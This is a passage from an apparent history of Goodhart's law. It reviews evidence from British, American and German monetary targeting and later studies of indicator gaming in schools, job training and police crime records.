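Hotson, an economist who worked on the monetary forecasts, recalls in *British Monetary Targets, 1976 to 1987* (2010) that the Bank's most robust equation related the demand for banknotes to consumer spending. Its statisticians used the equation to tell the printing works how many notes to produce. Money was at stake in this decision, but the Bank was trying to meet the public's demand for notes, not to change it, so Goodhart's observation does not apply to that kind of use.

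The table lists the published targets up to 1981. The figures come from Needham and from *The long road to 1981*, a history of how the targets developed.

| Period | Aggregate | Target growth | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976/77, set in July | M3 | 12% | 10% |
| 1976/77, set in December | £M3 | 9–13% | 8% |
| 1977/78 | £M3 | 9–13% | 16% |
| 1978/79 | £M3 | 8–12% | 11% |
| June 1979 to April 1980 | £M3 | 7–11% | 9.6% |
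| February 1980 to April 1981 | £M3 | 7–11% | 19.1% |

Both overshoots came in periods when the corset, the Bank's scheme for restraining deposits, was off most of the time. With so few periods this could be a coincidence, but there is reason to suspect a link because the corset acted directly on the deposits included in £M3.

### The end of the corset

The corset penalised a bank whose interest-bearing deposits grew faster than the Bank of England allowed. Suppose one company has £1 million to spare and another wants to borrow it. Normally the first company deposits the money, the bank lends it to the second, and the deposit counts towards £M3. Under the corset, the bank could instead guarantee the borrower's IOU and help sell it to the first company. The borrower still gets the loan, and the lender holds something almost as safe and as easy to turn into cash as a deposit, but £M3 is £1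 million lower than it would have been.

The Bank of England's *The supplementary special deposits scheme* acknowledges that such diversions may have partly offset the scheme's effect on the money figures "in an economic sense". After the government abolished exchange controls in October 1979, British companies could also do this business through banks overseas, which made the corset almost useless. The authorities ended it in June 1980.

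In March 1980 Geoffrey Howe, the Conservative Chancellor, launched the Medium-Term Financial Strategy. It set four years of falling ranges for £M3 growth, from 7–11% in 1980/81 to 4–8% in 1983/84, and promised that controlling money would bring down inflation. On 3 July the authorities cut the official interest rate from 17% to 16%. According to *The origins of the Budget in 1980*, the premise was that the £M3 figures were improving. *Chronology of events* gives a different reason, the pressure on companies, and notes that £M3 was already above its range.

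Figures available in early August showed that £M3 had risen by nearly 5% in July 1980, when the Bank of England had forecast just over 2%. The Bank's *Economic commentary* (1980) attributed much of the increase to the end of the corset. In November, Nigel Lawson, then a Treasury minister, told Parliament that the return of business to the banks may have accounted for between 4 and 6 percentage points of the 8% rise over July and August (Hansard, 1980).

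The remaining 2 to 4% in two months is equivalent to between 13% and 27% a year, so £M3 was growing too fast even without the distortion. By December, according to Hansard, Lawson put underlying growth at about 19% a year. In a speech the Bank of England printed that month, the Governor said the corset had seriously distorted the figures both while it was in force and after its removal. If so, the 9.6% recorded for 1979/80, which was comfortably inside the target range, understated growth.

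This is the best British evidence that trying to control an aggregate can make it a worse guide. Banks and their customers responded to the control in ways that loosened the link between £M3 and credit. But they were reacting to a penalty on deposits, and would presumably have done the same if Howe had never announced a target. The forecast error was also surprisingly large, given that the Bank knew about the diversions and when the incentive for them would end.

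### Missed targets and falling inflation

The velocity of broad money had been rising before 1980. Needham's figures for M3 and nominal GDP imply that it rose by about 27% over the three financial years from 1974/75 to 1976/77. In 1975/76 M3 grew by 9% while nominal GDP grew by 26%. Healey aimed at the time to keep M3 growing more slowly than nominal GDP, and rapid inflation made this easy. The rise in velocity reversed part of the fall of 1971 to 1973, as Artis and Lewis would have expected if people had been left holding more money than they wanted.

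Velocity then began to fall. £M3 grew by 18.5% in the financial year 1980/81, while retail prices rose by 12.6% in the year to March 1981 and output fell, so velocity must have dropped by roughly 5% or more. Anyone extrapolating the 1970s trend would have expected much more inflation than Britain had. Inflation peaked at 21.9% in May 1980 and was below 5% by 1983.

Some of the fall in inflation came from a tax change dropping out of the annual rate. In June 1979 Howe had raised the standard rate of VAT, the tax on most purchases, from 8% to 15%, which lifted annual inflation for twelve months. The larger part of the fall came with a deep recession, very high interest rates and a strong pound. Alan Walters, Margaret Thatcher's economic adviser, helped arrange for the Swiss economist Jürg Niehans to study British policy. Niehans concluded that it had been too tight and should be loosened quickly,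 although judged by £M3 alone it was far too loose.

Tight policy may even have made £M3 grow faster for a while. *The long road to 1981* reports that David Cobham attributed the overshoot to heavy government borrowing and, to a lesser extent, bank lending. Lending was high partly because business was returning to the banks after the corset ended, and partly because companies were under financial pressure. A firm whose sales had collapsed might borrow to pay wages. Recessions also tend to widen government deficits. In the simple model of money demand, a higher interest rate reduces the money stock, but through the identity above, a recession can increase it.

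*Making a Modern Central Bank* describes how the Bank also reduced the growth of £M3 by selling more long-term debt than the government needed to finance its borrowing. If the government borrows £10 billion, sells £10 billion of debt to the public, and banks lend £8 billion, £M3 rises by £8 billion, leaving aside flows from abroad. If it sells £13 billion of debt instead, £M3 rises by £5 billion. Bank lending is the same in both cases, but the buyers of the extra debt hold bonds instead of deposits. They may spend a little less as a result, so the operation was not wholly cosmetic, but it still fits Goodhart's later point about authorities that change their own conduct to claim a success.

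Lawson, who became Chancellor in 1983, suspended the £M3 target in October 1985. The government set a final £M3 target for 1986/87, then tried to keep the pound in line with the Deutschmark, and targeted inflation directly from 1992.

### The American breakdown came first

The order of events is clearer in the United States, where the older money relations broke down before the Federal Reserve set a formal target. In *The Case of the Missing Money* (1976), Stephen Goldfeld reported that an equation for M1 had worked well until 1973, then began to predict far more money than Americans held. Neil Berkman, in a paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, dated the breakdown of the older relations between money, income and interest rates to some time in 1974. The Federal Reserve's first formal target covered the year from March 1975.

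The Federal Reserve had given money growth some weight in its internal instructions since 1970, so anyone who counts this as pressure for control can still argue that use came before the failure. Berkman's more specific explanation was that American law limited the interest banks could pay on deposits. When market rates were high, this limit gave customers a good reason to hold less in their current accounts, and gave banks and others a good reason to invent substitutes. The substitutes were a way around the regulation of deposit rates, which was decades older than the money targets.

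The M1 targets that followed come closer to a real test, because M1 was still of some use for predicting prices. Friedman and Kuttner (1996), in *A Price Target for U.S. Monetary Policy?*, first checked whether the Federal Reserve had acted on its targets. They related its main interest rate to inflation, unemployment and the gap between M1 and the middle of its target range. When M1 was 1% above the middle of the range, the interest rate was on average half a percentage point higher than inflation and unemployment would explain. The estimate was only marginally significant, but it suggests that the targets affected policy.

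They then tested how much M1 helped to predict prices and output beyond what past prices, output and interest rates already predicted. They repeated the test for 81 overlapping periods, the first ending in 1974 and the last in 1994. In early 1975, M1 accounted for about 14% of the variation in prices two years ahead and 6% of the variation in output. Its value for predicting prices then rose quickly. In a separate test, M1 was a statistically significant predictor of prices in every period that ended by early 1983, and in none that ended later.

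The relation could have weakened well before the test detected it, because each period covers between fifteen and twenty years, and the one ending in early 1983 contains more years without targets than with them. The results are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that the relation survived eight years of targets before collapsing.

The timing of the collapse fits equally well with the view that the pressure of monetary control broke the relation and the view that deregulation did. The Federal Reserve had tightened its control of money growth in October 1979 and kept this up for about three years. Over the same few years, Congress and the regulators allowed interest-bearing current accounts throughout the country and then accounts that paid close to market rates.

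Friedman and Kuttner tried to narrow down the causes. If the thermostat argument was right and the Federal Reserve had been using money to offset disturbances to spending, those disturbances should explain a growing share of the movements in money. They estimated that the share for M1 peaked at 17% in 1980 and was close to zero from the mid-1980s. They also found some sign that monetary policy had lost its influence over the economy, but only in the early 1990s, which was too late to be the cause. The demand for money did change at about the right time. Its unexplained movements nearly doubled, relative to those in spending, between the early 1980s and the early 1990s.

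These results depend on the assumptions Friedman and Kuttner used to separate kinds of disturbance, such as that a shift in money demand has no effect on output within the same quarter. They also admitted that the timing was not exact. Tracing the breakdown to unstable money demand does not explain why demand became unstable. They listed new technology, deregulation, new kinds of deposit and global markets as reasons, and concluded that Federal Reserve policy had not created the breakdown. But if the high interest rates of 1979 to 1982 encouraged people to use the new deposits, policy contributed indirectly.

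### Targeted and untargeted aggregates

Andersen's *The stability of money demand functions* (1985), a Bank for International Settlements paper, comes closest to testing Goodhart's claim that the chosen aggregate fared worst. Andersen estimated comparable equations for money demand and interest rates in the seven major economies. P. D. Jonson and R. W. Rankin, summarising the results in *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, reported that in each country the targeted aggregate had a different relation with the economy from the other aggregates. They inferred that people had responded differently to targeted aggregates.

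Finding a difference in all seven countries is striking, but it is a weaker result than finding a deterioration. Andersen was also studying another question, which was what happens when the amount of money in the economy departs from the amount people want to hold. Most equations assume that the public decides how much money there is. In Andersen's alternative, banks and the authorities decide in the short run, and interest rates adjust afterwards.

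His approach suggests another reading of the result. A central bank that tries to hold one aggregate to a path has more influence over that aggregate's short-run movements than over those of the others. An equation that treats these movements as the public's choice will then give different coefficients for the targeted aggregate, even if no depositor has noticed the target. Control has still changed the regularity, as Goodhart said it would, but through the central bank's behaviour rather than the public's.

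Economists have seldom tested Goodhart's law by name. Evans (1985), in *Money, Output and Goodhart's Law*, applied it to money and output in the United States. Friedman and Kuttner's later results suggest that this relation was a difficult one on which to test the law. In their significance tests, M1 did not help to predict output in any of the 81 periods, and if the relation was never reliable, targeting could have done little to weaken it. Takeda and Ueda, in *Uncovering the Goodhart's Law*, built a model of the Japanese economy in which monetary policy switches between regimes. The model reproduced how much velocity varied and how it moved with interest rates, but not the long decline in velocity that actually occurred, so it provides little evidence on whether policy caused that decline.

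### Choosing the best of several

If central banks tended to pick the monetary aggregate with the most stable record, this alone could make targeted aggregates turn out less stable than their records suggested. An invented example illustrates how large this effect could be.

Suppose a central bank has four aggregates to choose from. In any decade, the equation for each one has a typical forecast error of either 1% or 3%, with equal probability, regardless of its error in the previous decade. All four therefore have the same long-run average error of 2%. The bank chooses the one that had the lowest error in the past decade and picks at random if there is a tie.

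| | Average error, past decade | Average error, next decade | Chance that the error rises from 1% to 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen aggregate | 1.1% | 2% | 47% |
| Each of the others | 2.3% | 2% | 18% |

The chosen aggregate almost certainly had a good decade, since the chance that all four had a bad one is only 1 in 16. Its average error then nearly doubles, while the average for the others falls slightly. An observer comparing countries would find that only the targeted aggregates had deteriorated, although nobody in the example reacts to the target.

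Jonson and Rankin came close to this argument. They called the past stability of money demand "in some ways a historical accident" and pointed out in *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics* that economists had looked for definitions of money that fitted. However, they put more weight on regulation. Money and income rose and fell together while governments controlled interest rates and rationed credit, but the correlation did not outlast those controls.

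Selection cannot easily explain everything Goodhart reported. He wrote that the worst failure was "almost always" in the preferred aggregate, but in the example the chosen aggregate gets worse less than half the time. It is more likely than the others to get worse after the choice, but no more likely to have the largest errors. Other invented numbers would give a stronger or weaker pattern, and nobody knows which would suit the 1970s. Selection also does not fit Britain, which published a target for £M3 after the equation had failed.

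### Germany

German money demand is a strong test of whether targets destroy relations, because the Bundesbank, West Germany's central bank, kept money targets from the end of 1974 until the euro arrived in 1999, longer than any other large central bank. *Monetary Targeting in Practice* (Schmid, 1999) traces the policy to the inflation of the early 1970s and the end of fixed exchange rates, much the same circumstances as elsewhere. *Modeling the Demand for M3 in the Unified Germany* (Wolters, Teräsvirta and Lütkepohl, 1998) still fits a stable equation for broad money to data from 1976 to 1994, after allowing for the jump when East Germany adopted the Deutschmark in 1990.

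A defender of Goodhart's sentence can reply that the Bundesbank never put much pressure on the relation. It missed its money-growth target in 11 of 24 years. Boeva and Vaubel, in *Did the Bundesbank Target Monetary Expansion or Inflation?*, cite a study by Jürgen von Hagen which found that money growth from 1979 to 1993 was uncorrelated with the announced targets. Money tended to grow more slowly than its target when inflation was above the Bundesbank's objective, and faster when inflation was below it. A central bank that behaves like this is setting policy according to inflation, even when that means missing its money target.

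The reply is partly persuasive, but it also weakens Goodhart's sentence. If a target counts as pressure only when officials pursue it at the expense of everything else, the Federal Reserve's targets hardly count either, and Britain cut interest rates in 1980 while £M3 was above its target range. The reply also leaves out an obvious difference between the countries. Germany had freed its banks' interest rates in 1967, seven years before its first target, so it did not go through the change that upset the aggregates in Britain and America. That fits Hacche's 1974 warning about banking regulations better than it fits a law about control.

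Bomhoff (1985), in *Monetary Targeting in West Germany, Holland, and Switzerland*, found that in Germany too, temporary changes in short-term interest rates caused blips in the money figures as people moved funds between kinds of deposit. The Bundesbank could ignore a blip if it expected the old relation to return.

Its successor, the European Central Bank, gave money more weight than most central banks do, but it published only a reference value for money growth and did not commit to hitting it. By the early 2000s many economists still thought that the demand for money in the euro area had become unstable. Hall, Swamy and Tavlas re-estimated it with uncertainty as an added influence, as Milton Friedman had suggested in 1956. Goodhart (2006) asked whether his own law could explain the euro area's experience. Instability under such a loose commitment weakens the view that pressure was the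 deciding factor in Germany.

### Repairs after the event

Economists have since fitted stable equations to most episodes in which money demand broke down, but each time they had to add something that officials did not have at the time.

In 1991, David Hendry and Neil Ericsson published a model of British broad money from 1878 to 1975. In their equation, people adjusted their holdings faster when these were far from the amount they wanted. In *The Demand for Broad Money in the United Kingdom, 1878–1993* (1998), Ericsson, Hendry and Kevin Prestwich extended the equation through the years of monetary targets. They reported that its coefficients stayed constant, provided that they allowed for the interest that deposits had come to pay when measuring the cost of holding money, and included a measure of credit deregulation. Hacche had tried a cruder version of the interest adjustment in 1974 by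 adding the interest rate on certificates of deposit.

To model American M1 from 1960 to 1988, Baba, Hendry and Starr needed a longer list of variables, which included inflation, the yield and riskiness of long-term bonds, and the interest on newly invented accounts. They phased in the interest on new accounts along a learning curve. If an account pays 8% but only a quarter of its effect has come through, it counts as paying 2%. With these additions, their equation accounted for the missing money of the 1970s and two later breakdowns, with a typical error of 0.4%.

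Robert Lucas returned to the subject with Juan Pablo Nicolini in *On the Stability of Money Demand* (2015). They changed the definition of money instead of adding variables. From 1982 American banks could offer money market deposit accounts, which paid market interest and allowed a few cheques a month. The official M1 left them out. Lucas and Nicolini included them and found that the new aggregate had a steady relation with income and interest rates from 1915 to 2012. If they are right, Americans' wish to hold spendable money had not changed much, but M1 no longer counted all of that money.

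Luca Benati, Lucas, Nicolini and Warren Weber then compared 38 countries in *International Evidence on Long-Run Money Demand* (2021). In most of them, M1 relative to GDP had a long-run relation with the short-term interest rate, although the usual equation had to be modified for very low rates. They estimated elasticities of 0.3 to 0.6 in absolute value. If the interest rate doubles from 4% to 8%, people eventually hold 19% less money relative to income at the lower elasticity and 34% less at the higher one. The British target ranges for £M3 were only four percentage points wide. A relation can be real and last for a century, yet still be far too loose for an official to use in choosing next year's money growth.

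These repairs count against the strongest reading of Goodhart's sentence. If people's demand for money had stopped following any stable pattern under pressure, modest changes to the definition of money or the interest rate in the equation should not restore one. The repairs also point to a cause, since most of the added variables describe new accounts, interest on deposits or looser regulation. None of the repaired equations includes a variable for whether the authorities had a target.

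Equations fitted in hindsight are much less useful as a defence of monetary targeting. An official in December 1982 had to decide at once whether to count the new accounts as money or savings, with no data on how people would use them. The Federal Reserve had already tried a repair in real time by redefining its aggregates in 1980, and Berkman immediately argued that most of the new definitions made no sense in principle and had no empirical support. Researchers who look back can try many variables and definitions and keep the ones that fit, so their equations may later disappoint in the same way as the aggregate chosen from four.

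*The Predictive Failure of the Baba, Hendry and Starr Model of M1* (1998), by Gregory Hess, Christopher Jones and Richard Porter, tested that model of American M1 on data from after 1988 and found that it predicted them poorly. The Federal Reserve had already given up its M1 target when that period began, so pressure from the target cannot explain the failure.

### Money without a target

The Federal Reserve stopped setting a target for M1 in 1987 and publicly downgraded its targets for the broader aggregates in 1993. If the pressure of targeting had weakened the relations between money and the economy, they have since had decades to recover. American M2, which now adds small time deposits and retail money market funds to M1, grew by more than a quarter in the year to February 2021, and inflation reached 9% in mid-2022. Several monetarists had predicted something like this. But velocity had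 also fallen steeply in 2020, and shortages and energy prices explain part of the inflation. The episode is therefore weak evidence that an old relation had revived because officials were no longer using it.

The Federal Reserve has recently shown some renewed interest in money. *All roads lead to the Sumner singularity* (Kirchner, 2026) cites the economist Bill Nelson's observation that the Federal Reserve's latest report to Congress discussed M2, apparently the first mention of any monetary aggregate in that report in ten years. Kevin Warsh, the Federal Reserve's chairman, has shown interest in the aggregates as an information variable, a figure officials consult for what it may indicate about spending and prices without committing to return it to a set path. Goodhart recommended much the same use of the money figures in the 1970s.

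## 1980s to the present: later tests on Campbell's own ground

Economists and statisticians have since studied schools, job placement and policing with the comparisons that most of Campbell's cases lacked.

Studies of an indicator's effects can produce three distinct findings. The indicator can lose accuracy, as when test scores rise faster than knowledge. People can change their work to suit the indicator, for example by dropping science to make time for arithmetic. The pupils, jobseekers or victims whom the work is meant to help can end up worse off overall. Campbell's two laws cover only the first two findings, and the overall outcome can improve even while both laws hold.

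### Two tests in Texas

In the 1990s Texas rated its schools by how many pupils passed a state test, the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS). Pupils had to pass it to graduate, and the results affected the evaluations of teachers and principals. Scores rose so quickly that people spoke of a "Texas miracle".

Some of the rise may have been score inflation, meaning a gain in scores without an equal gain in the skills the test is meant to measure. To detect it, researchers need a second test of the same skills that nobody has much reason to prepare for. If pupils have only practised the question types common on one test and have not become better readers, their scores should rise mainly on that test rather than on both.

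Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000), in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, used the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of pupils across the country. It produces no results for individual pupils or schools, so teachers gain nothing from raising its scores. To compare gains on the two tests, Klein and colleagues divided each gain by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely pupils' scores are spread. On this scale, small classes in a Tennessee experiment had raised reading scores by about 0.25.

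Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores in Texas rose on NAEP by 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour. The gains on TAAS were at least twice as large, ranging from 0.31 to 0.49 for different groups. In fourth-grade maths, Texas gained 0.25 to 0.43 on NAEP over a similar period, clearly more than the country as a whole, but its gains on TAAS were larger still. The gap between black and white pupils narrowed sharply on TAAS but widened slightly on NAEP.

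Pupils may try less hard on a test that doesn't count, but this doesn't affect the gain if their effort is equally low each time. Differences in content are a more serious objection. TAAS followed the Texas curriculum and NAEP a national framework, so pupils could have learned things that NAEP did not cover. Klein and colleagues doubted that reading and maths could differ so much between Texas and the rest of the country. They also noted that some pupils may have reached the top of the TAAS scale, in which case the true difference between the tests was larger than it appeared.

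They did not observe what caused the difference. Texas published the questions after each test, and the next year's test looked much the same, so practice on old questions is a plausible explanation. Teachers also reported spending much of their class time on test preparation.

Earlier that year, a separate team at RAND, the research institute where Klein and his co-authors worked, had praised Texas's progress on NAEP, and Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* treated the two reports as contradictory. The reports do disagree about how impressive the NAEP results were, but even on the more favourable reading, the TAAS gains were much larger than the NAEP gains, and that difference is the evidence for inflation. On both readings, Texan pupils improved. TAAS had become a poor measure of how much they improved, but this doesn't show that the state's schools had got worse.

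Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools. School averages on these tests correlated strongly with one another (0.71 to 0.88), but the correlation between TAAS maths and the other maths test was 0.02. If that held across the state, TAAS averages would have been useless for telling good schools from bad ones. However, the 20 schools were not a representative sample, and nobody had made the same comparison before Texas attached rewards to the scores.

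### What Chicago's pupils got better at

Researchers could look more closely at Chicago, following individual pupils and examining their answers. From 1996–97 the city put a school on probation if fewer than 15% of its pupils reached the national norm in reading on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills. Staff at these schools could lose their posts. Pupils in the third, sixth and eighth grades had to reach a minimum score or go to summer school, and those who failed again repeated the year.

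Jacob (2002), in *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, compared Chicago's scores with the city's earlier trend and with scores in other Midwestern cities that had no such policy. By 2000, Chicago's scores were about 0.3 standard deviations above that trend in maths and about 0.2 above it in reading. The other cities' scores hardly changed, so a general improvement in American schooling does not explain the gains.

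Chicago's pupils also took a state test, to which the new policy attached no stakes. Their scores on it kept rising, but no faster than before, and after allowing for trends in other Illinois cities, Jacob estimated that the policy had a slightly negative effect on them. This comparison may make the gains on the city test look less real than they were. Before the policy, the state test was the one schools worried about, because newspapers printed the results and the state used them to put weak schools on a watch list. If teachers then switched their preparation to the city's test, that would have held the state scores down.

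Jacob compared answers to individual questions from pupils who had taken an identical version of the maths test before and after the policy. The share of correct answers rose by 3.9 percentage points on computation and basic number concepts, but by only 1.7 points on harder skills such as estimation and word problems. Computation is easy to drill and made up much of the city's test. In reading, the gains differed little by question type, but they grew from 3.6 points on the first fifth of the test to 6.7 points on the last fifth, apparently because pupils now kept concentrating to the end.

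The extra effort can make a score more accurate while distorting the gain from one year to the next. A pupil who used to give up halfway and now finishes the test may get a score that better reflects her reading, but the rise in her score exaggerates how much she has learned, because part of it comes from the added effort.

The share of pupils in special education, many of whose scores did not count, also rose from 11.6% to 13.9%, and schools held back more pupils in grades where the promotion rule did not apply. Scores in science and social studies, which carried no stakes, improved, but scores in maths and reading rose two to four times as much. Jacob concluded that teachers had shifted effort towards the rewarded subjects.

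### Texan pupils as adults

Scores on a second test still measure only how well pupils do on tests. In *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings*, Deming, Cohodes and colleagues followed five cohorts of Texan pupils, nearly 890,000 people, into college and work. They introduce the study by citing Campbell for the claim that a measure loses its diagnostic value once it becomes the basis for judging performance, which is stronger than what he wrote. Their results concern whether the pupils were better off, a question his laws leave open.

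Texas rated a high school by the pass rate of its weakest group of pupils in their weakest subject. To avoid the lowest rating, "Low-Performing", a school needed a pass rate of 25% in 1995, and the requirement rose by five points a year to 50% in 2000, so a school could be safe one year and at risk the next without changing. Deming and colleagues predicted each school's risk from its pupils' earlier scores and backgrounds, then compared year groups in the same school that faced different risks.

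The effects depended on which rating the school was close to. The table shows the estimates for pupils who had failed an eighth-grade exam, who were the most likely to lower a school's rating.

| Effect on pupils who had failed an earlier exam | School at risk of "Low-Performing" | School with a chance of "Recognized", a high rating |
|---|---|---|
| Passing tenth-grade maths on time | +4.7 points | no clear effect |
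| Attending a four-year college | +1.9 points | −1.8 points |
| Completing a bachelor's degree | +1.3 points | −0.7 points |
| Yearly earnings at 25 | +$298 | −$748 |

Schools threatened with the lowest rating were usually large, and many of their pupils were failing. They could avoid the rating only by teaching a lot of pupils more maths, and their pupils later took more maths courses, including some well beyond the level of the test. Schools close to the high rating were smaller and had few weak pupils. They could reach it by moving a handful of those pupils into special education, where their scores did not count. Weak pupils in these schools were 2.4 percentage points more likely to enter special education in high school, against a normal rate of about 2%. Those pupils no longer had to pass the exam to graduate, and they took less maths.

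When Deming and colleagues adjusted for special education, the harm disappeared. This suggests that reclassification caused it, but does not prove it, since schools chose whom to reclassify and may have picked pupils who were going to do badly anyway. The study compares only schools within the same system, so it does not show whether Texas would have done better without ratings. Even so, the same test in the same state helped some pupils and harmed others, and neither the rise in TAAS scores alone nor the evidence of inflation alone would have revealed either effect.

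### Altered answers and generous marking

Some staff raised scores by changing pupils' answers rather than by drilling pupils. Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, looked for Chicago classrooms where scores jumped and then fell back, and where many pupils gave the same suspicious run of answers. They estimated that a teacher or administrator cheated seriously in at least 4–5% of elementary classrooms each year. Chicago later retested some classrooms under close supervision, and scores fell sharply in those the method had flagged.

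Cheating became more common after the 1996–97 policy, but Jacob reports that it explains only a tiny part of the rise in scores. Most of the score inflation in Chicago therefore did not come from cheating, so catching cheats would have done little to reduce it.

In New York, manipulation was much more widespread and less obviously selfish. High-school pupils there take the Regents Examinations, which teachers at their own schools marked for most of the 2000s. The main pass mark was 65 out of 100. According to Andrews (2016), pupils were five times as likely to score 65 as 64 in English and fourteen times as likely in history.

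In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues estimated how many pupils should have scored just below the pass marks by fitting a smooth curve to the scores well away from those marks. Between 2004 and 2010, teachers raised about 44% of the scores that should have fallen just short to a pass. The raised scores made up about 6% of all exams in the core subjects.

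The exams lost more accuracy for some purposes than for others. A score of 65 was nearly useless for deciding whether a particular pupil deserved to pass. But if each altered score rose by four points, the average of all scores rose by less than a quarter of a point, which would hardly have misled an official comparing yearly averages.

The effect on pupils was also mixed. Dee and colleagues compared pupils who scored near the pass mark before and after the state stopped the practice, with somewhat higher scorers as a control group. Having a score raised to a pass made a pupil about 17 percentage points more likely to graduate from high school. It also made pupils about 10 points less likely to complete the requirements for an advanced diploma, perhaps because some moved on without the basics they would have learned on a second attempt.

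### Job training

Campbell cited Blau's finding that placement officers chose the applicants who were easiest to place. American job-training centres had a similar incentive under the Job Training Partnership Act, a 1982 law that funded training for disadvantaged people. Centres received extra money if enough trainees had jobs and good wages when they left the programme or soon afterwards.

The programme's goal was to raise earnings, which is a different quantity. In a simplified form of the model that Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2002), in *The Performance of Performance Standards*, set out, the value of training one person is

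value = sum over future years of (earnings with training − earnings without) / (1 + r)^year − cost

where r is the rate at which later earnings are discounted. The performance standard looked only at earnings with training, and only at the start. Imagine one applicant who would earn $20,000 untrained and $20,500 trained, and another who would earn $9,000 untrained and $12,000 trained. The second gains six times as much, but the first does more for the centre's figures. A third trainee, inspired to go on to college, earns almost nothing for a while and counts as a failure.

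Whether creaming, which these researchers call "cream skimming", wastes money depends on who benefits from training. If people with good prospects gain as much as people with poor ones, picking them does not lower total earnings, though it may be unfair. Heckman and colleagues could examine this because researchers had randomly assigned some applicants to training and turned others away. They found that cream skimming raised or lowered efficiency only slightly. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011) later explained in *Lessons for Advancing Future Performance Standards Systems* that training had raised earnings by similar amounts at most skill levels, with some sign of smaller gains for the least skilled.

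The short-term measures did worse. Heckman and colleagues found that they were only weakly related to the long-run effects of training, and sometimes negatively. Following up with trainees a few months later did not improve the measures. This is strong evidence against the performance standards, but weaker evidence for Campbell's law, which says that using an indicator corrupts it. A trainee's first wage does not show what the person would have earned without the training, so it would have been a poor guide to the training's value even if no centre had tried to improve its figures.

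Better evidence of corruption comes from the centres' records. Some centres waited to enrol people until they had found a job, then counted them as successes. Others kept unsuccessful trainees enrolled in "job clubs", or released them on dates when the failures would least harm the centre's results. Heckman and colleagues point out that none of this raised anybody's earnings. Caseworkers also favoured applicants who would help meet the placement goals, while telling researchers that they paid little attention to the standards.

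Reviewers have disagreed about how much such selection mattered. Barnow and Smith (2004), in *Performance Management of U.S. Job Training Programs*, concluded that performance systems encouraged cream skimming but failed to make training more effective. The 2011 summary, which shares an author with that review, calls the problem "overstated". It also accepts that staff selected applicants, but finds that differences in who took part came mainly from people's own choices and from not knowing about the programme. The distortion in staff's work therefore had only a modest effect on the programme's overall results.

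### Crimes that victims reported

For police figures, the nearest equivalent to an unrewarded test is a survey that asks people whether they have been victims of crime, because the police have no influence over the answers. In England and Wales the survey also asks victims whether the police learned of the crime, so statisticians can estimate how many offences should appear in police records.

The Office for National Statistics made this comparison in 2013 for the types of crime that both sources cover. It found that recorded crime fell about twice as fast as crime in the survey between 2006/07 and 2011/12. The following year, the police inspectorate checked a sample of victims' reports against the crime records. It estimated that forces had failed to record 19% of the crimes reported to them, including about a quarter of sexual offences and a third of violent ones.

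The records had clearly lost accuracy. Police work also suffered for some victims, since the police are less likely to investigate a crime they have not recorded. Yet the survey shows crime falling over these years, so part of the recorded fall was real.

### Stakes and checks

Campbell's laws predict more corruption where more depends on the number. Jacob and Levitt's evidence from Chicago supports this for cheating, which they found responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives. The evidence on teaching is less clear. Sixth-graders in the weakest schools, which had most to fear from probation, gained about 0.16 standard deviations more in maths than similar pupils in the strongest schools. But this larger gain was not necessarily more inflated, because the weakest schools also did relatively well on the state test, keeping roughly to their earlier trend while the strongest fell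 below it.

New York data allow several direct comparisons. The table gives Dee and colleagues' estimates of the share of scores just below the pass marks that teachers raised to passing.

| Source of pressure | Less pressure | More pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Years before and after school accountability | 60.0% | 42.4% |
| Schools that met or missed federal progress goals | 43.8% | 44.1% |
| Schools the city had graded A or B, against D or F | 42.1% | 43.4% |
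| Schools without and with staff bonuses tied partly to scores | 44.2% | 41.3% |

The bonus comparison is the strongest because schools were chosen at random, as part of an experiment, to be eligible for bonuses of up to $3,000 per staff member. None of the four comparisons shows a substantial increase under pressure. Dee and colleagues concluded that teachers were mostly trying to spare pupils the consequences of narrowly failing.

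That motive still depends on how people use the score. When New York phased out 55 as a pass mark for graduation, manipulation around 55 declined, and it grew around 65 as that mark became more important. The stakes that mattered were the pupils', so a study that looked only at staff pay would have missed them. Job-training centres were similar in that the rewards went into their budgets and not to the staff. Heckman and colleagues argue that even small awards had a strong effect because they brought recognition and helped officials' reputations.

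Checks had a larger and more consistent effect than changes in the stakes. In 2011, New York told schools to stop re-marking exams that had fallen just short of a pass. In the schools that would soon try central marking, the share of near-misses that teachers raised to a pass fell from 73% to 17% in a year. In 2012, teachers from other schools marked these schools' exams, and the share fell to about 0.4%, while it stayed at 12% in schools that still marked their own. The pass mark mattered as much to pupils as before, but the markers no longer knew them and could no longer re-mark their exams.

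English police records support the same conclusion. Regular outside audits of crime recording ended in 2007, at about the time recorded crime began to fall faster than the survey's estimate of crime. The records remained poor after the government dropped its last national police target in 2010, though many forces kept their own targets. After the 2014 inspection, inspectors began to check recording regularly, and by the early 2020s they estimated that forces were recording more than 90% of reported crime. Forces also faced heavy criticism in those years, so the audits may not explain all of the improvement.

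Checks of this kind keep scores accurate but do much less to protect teaching. Outside markers in Chicago would have found nothing wrong with the answer sheet of a child who had spent the winter on computation instead of science. Klein and colleagues recommended "audit testing", in which a state regularly gives pupils a second, outside test to see whether gains carry over. This can reveal narrow teaching, provided schools do not start preparing for the second test instead. More accurate scores also do not always help pupils. When New York stopped the generous marking, its exam results became more trustworthy, but some pupils who would have graduated under the old system did not.

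## 1996 and 1997: how the sentence was reworded

The best-known wording of Goodhart's law took its present form in two academic works on accountability, a 1996 book chapter by Keith Hoskin and a 1997 article on British universities by Marilyn Strathern. Neither author tested a claim about money. By then people in Britain had been citing the law for more than a decade, mostly to mock the government's monetary targets.

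### From footnote to reference book

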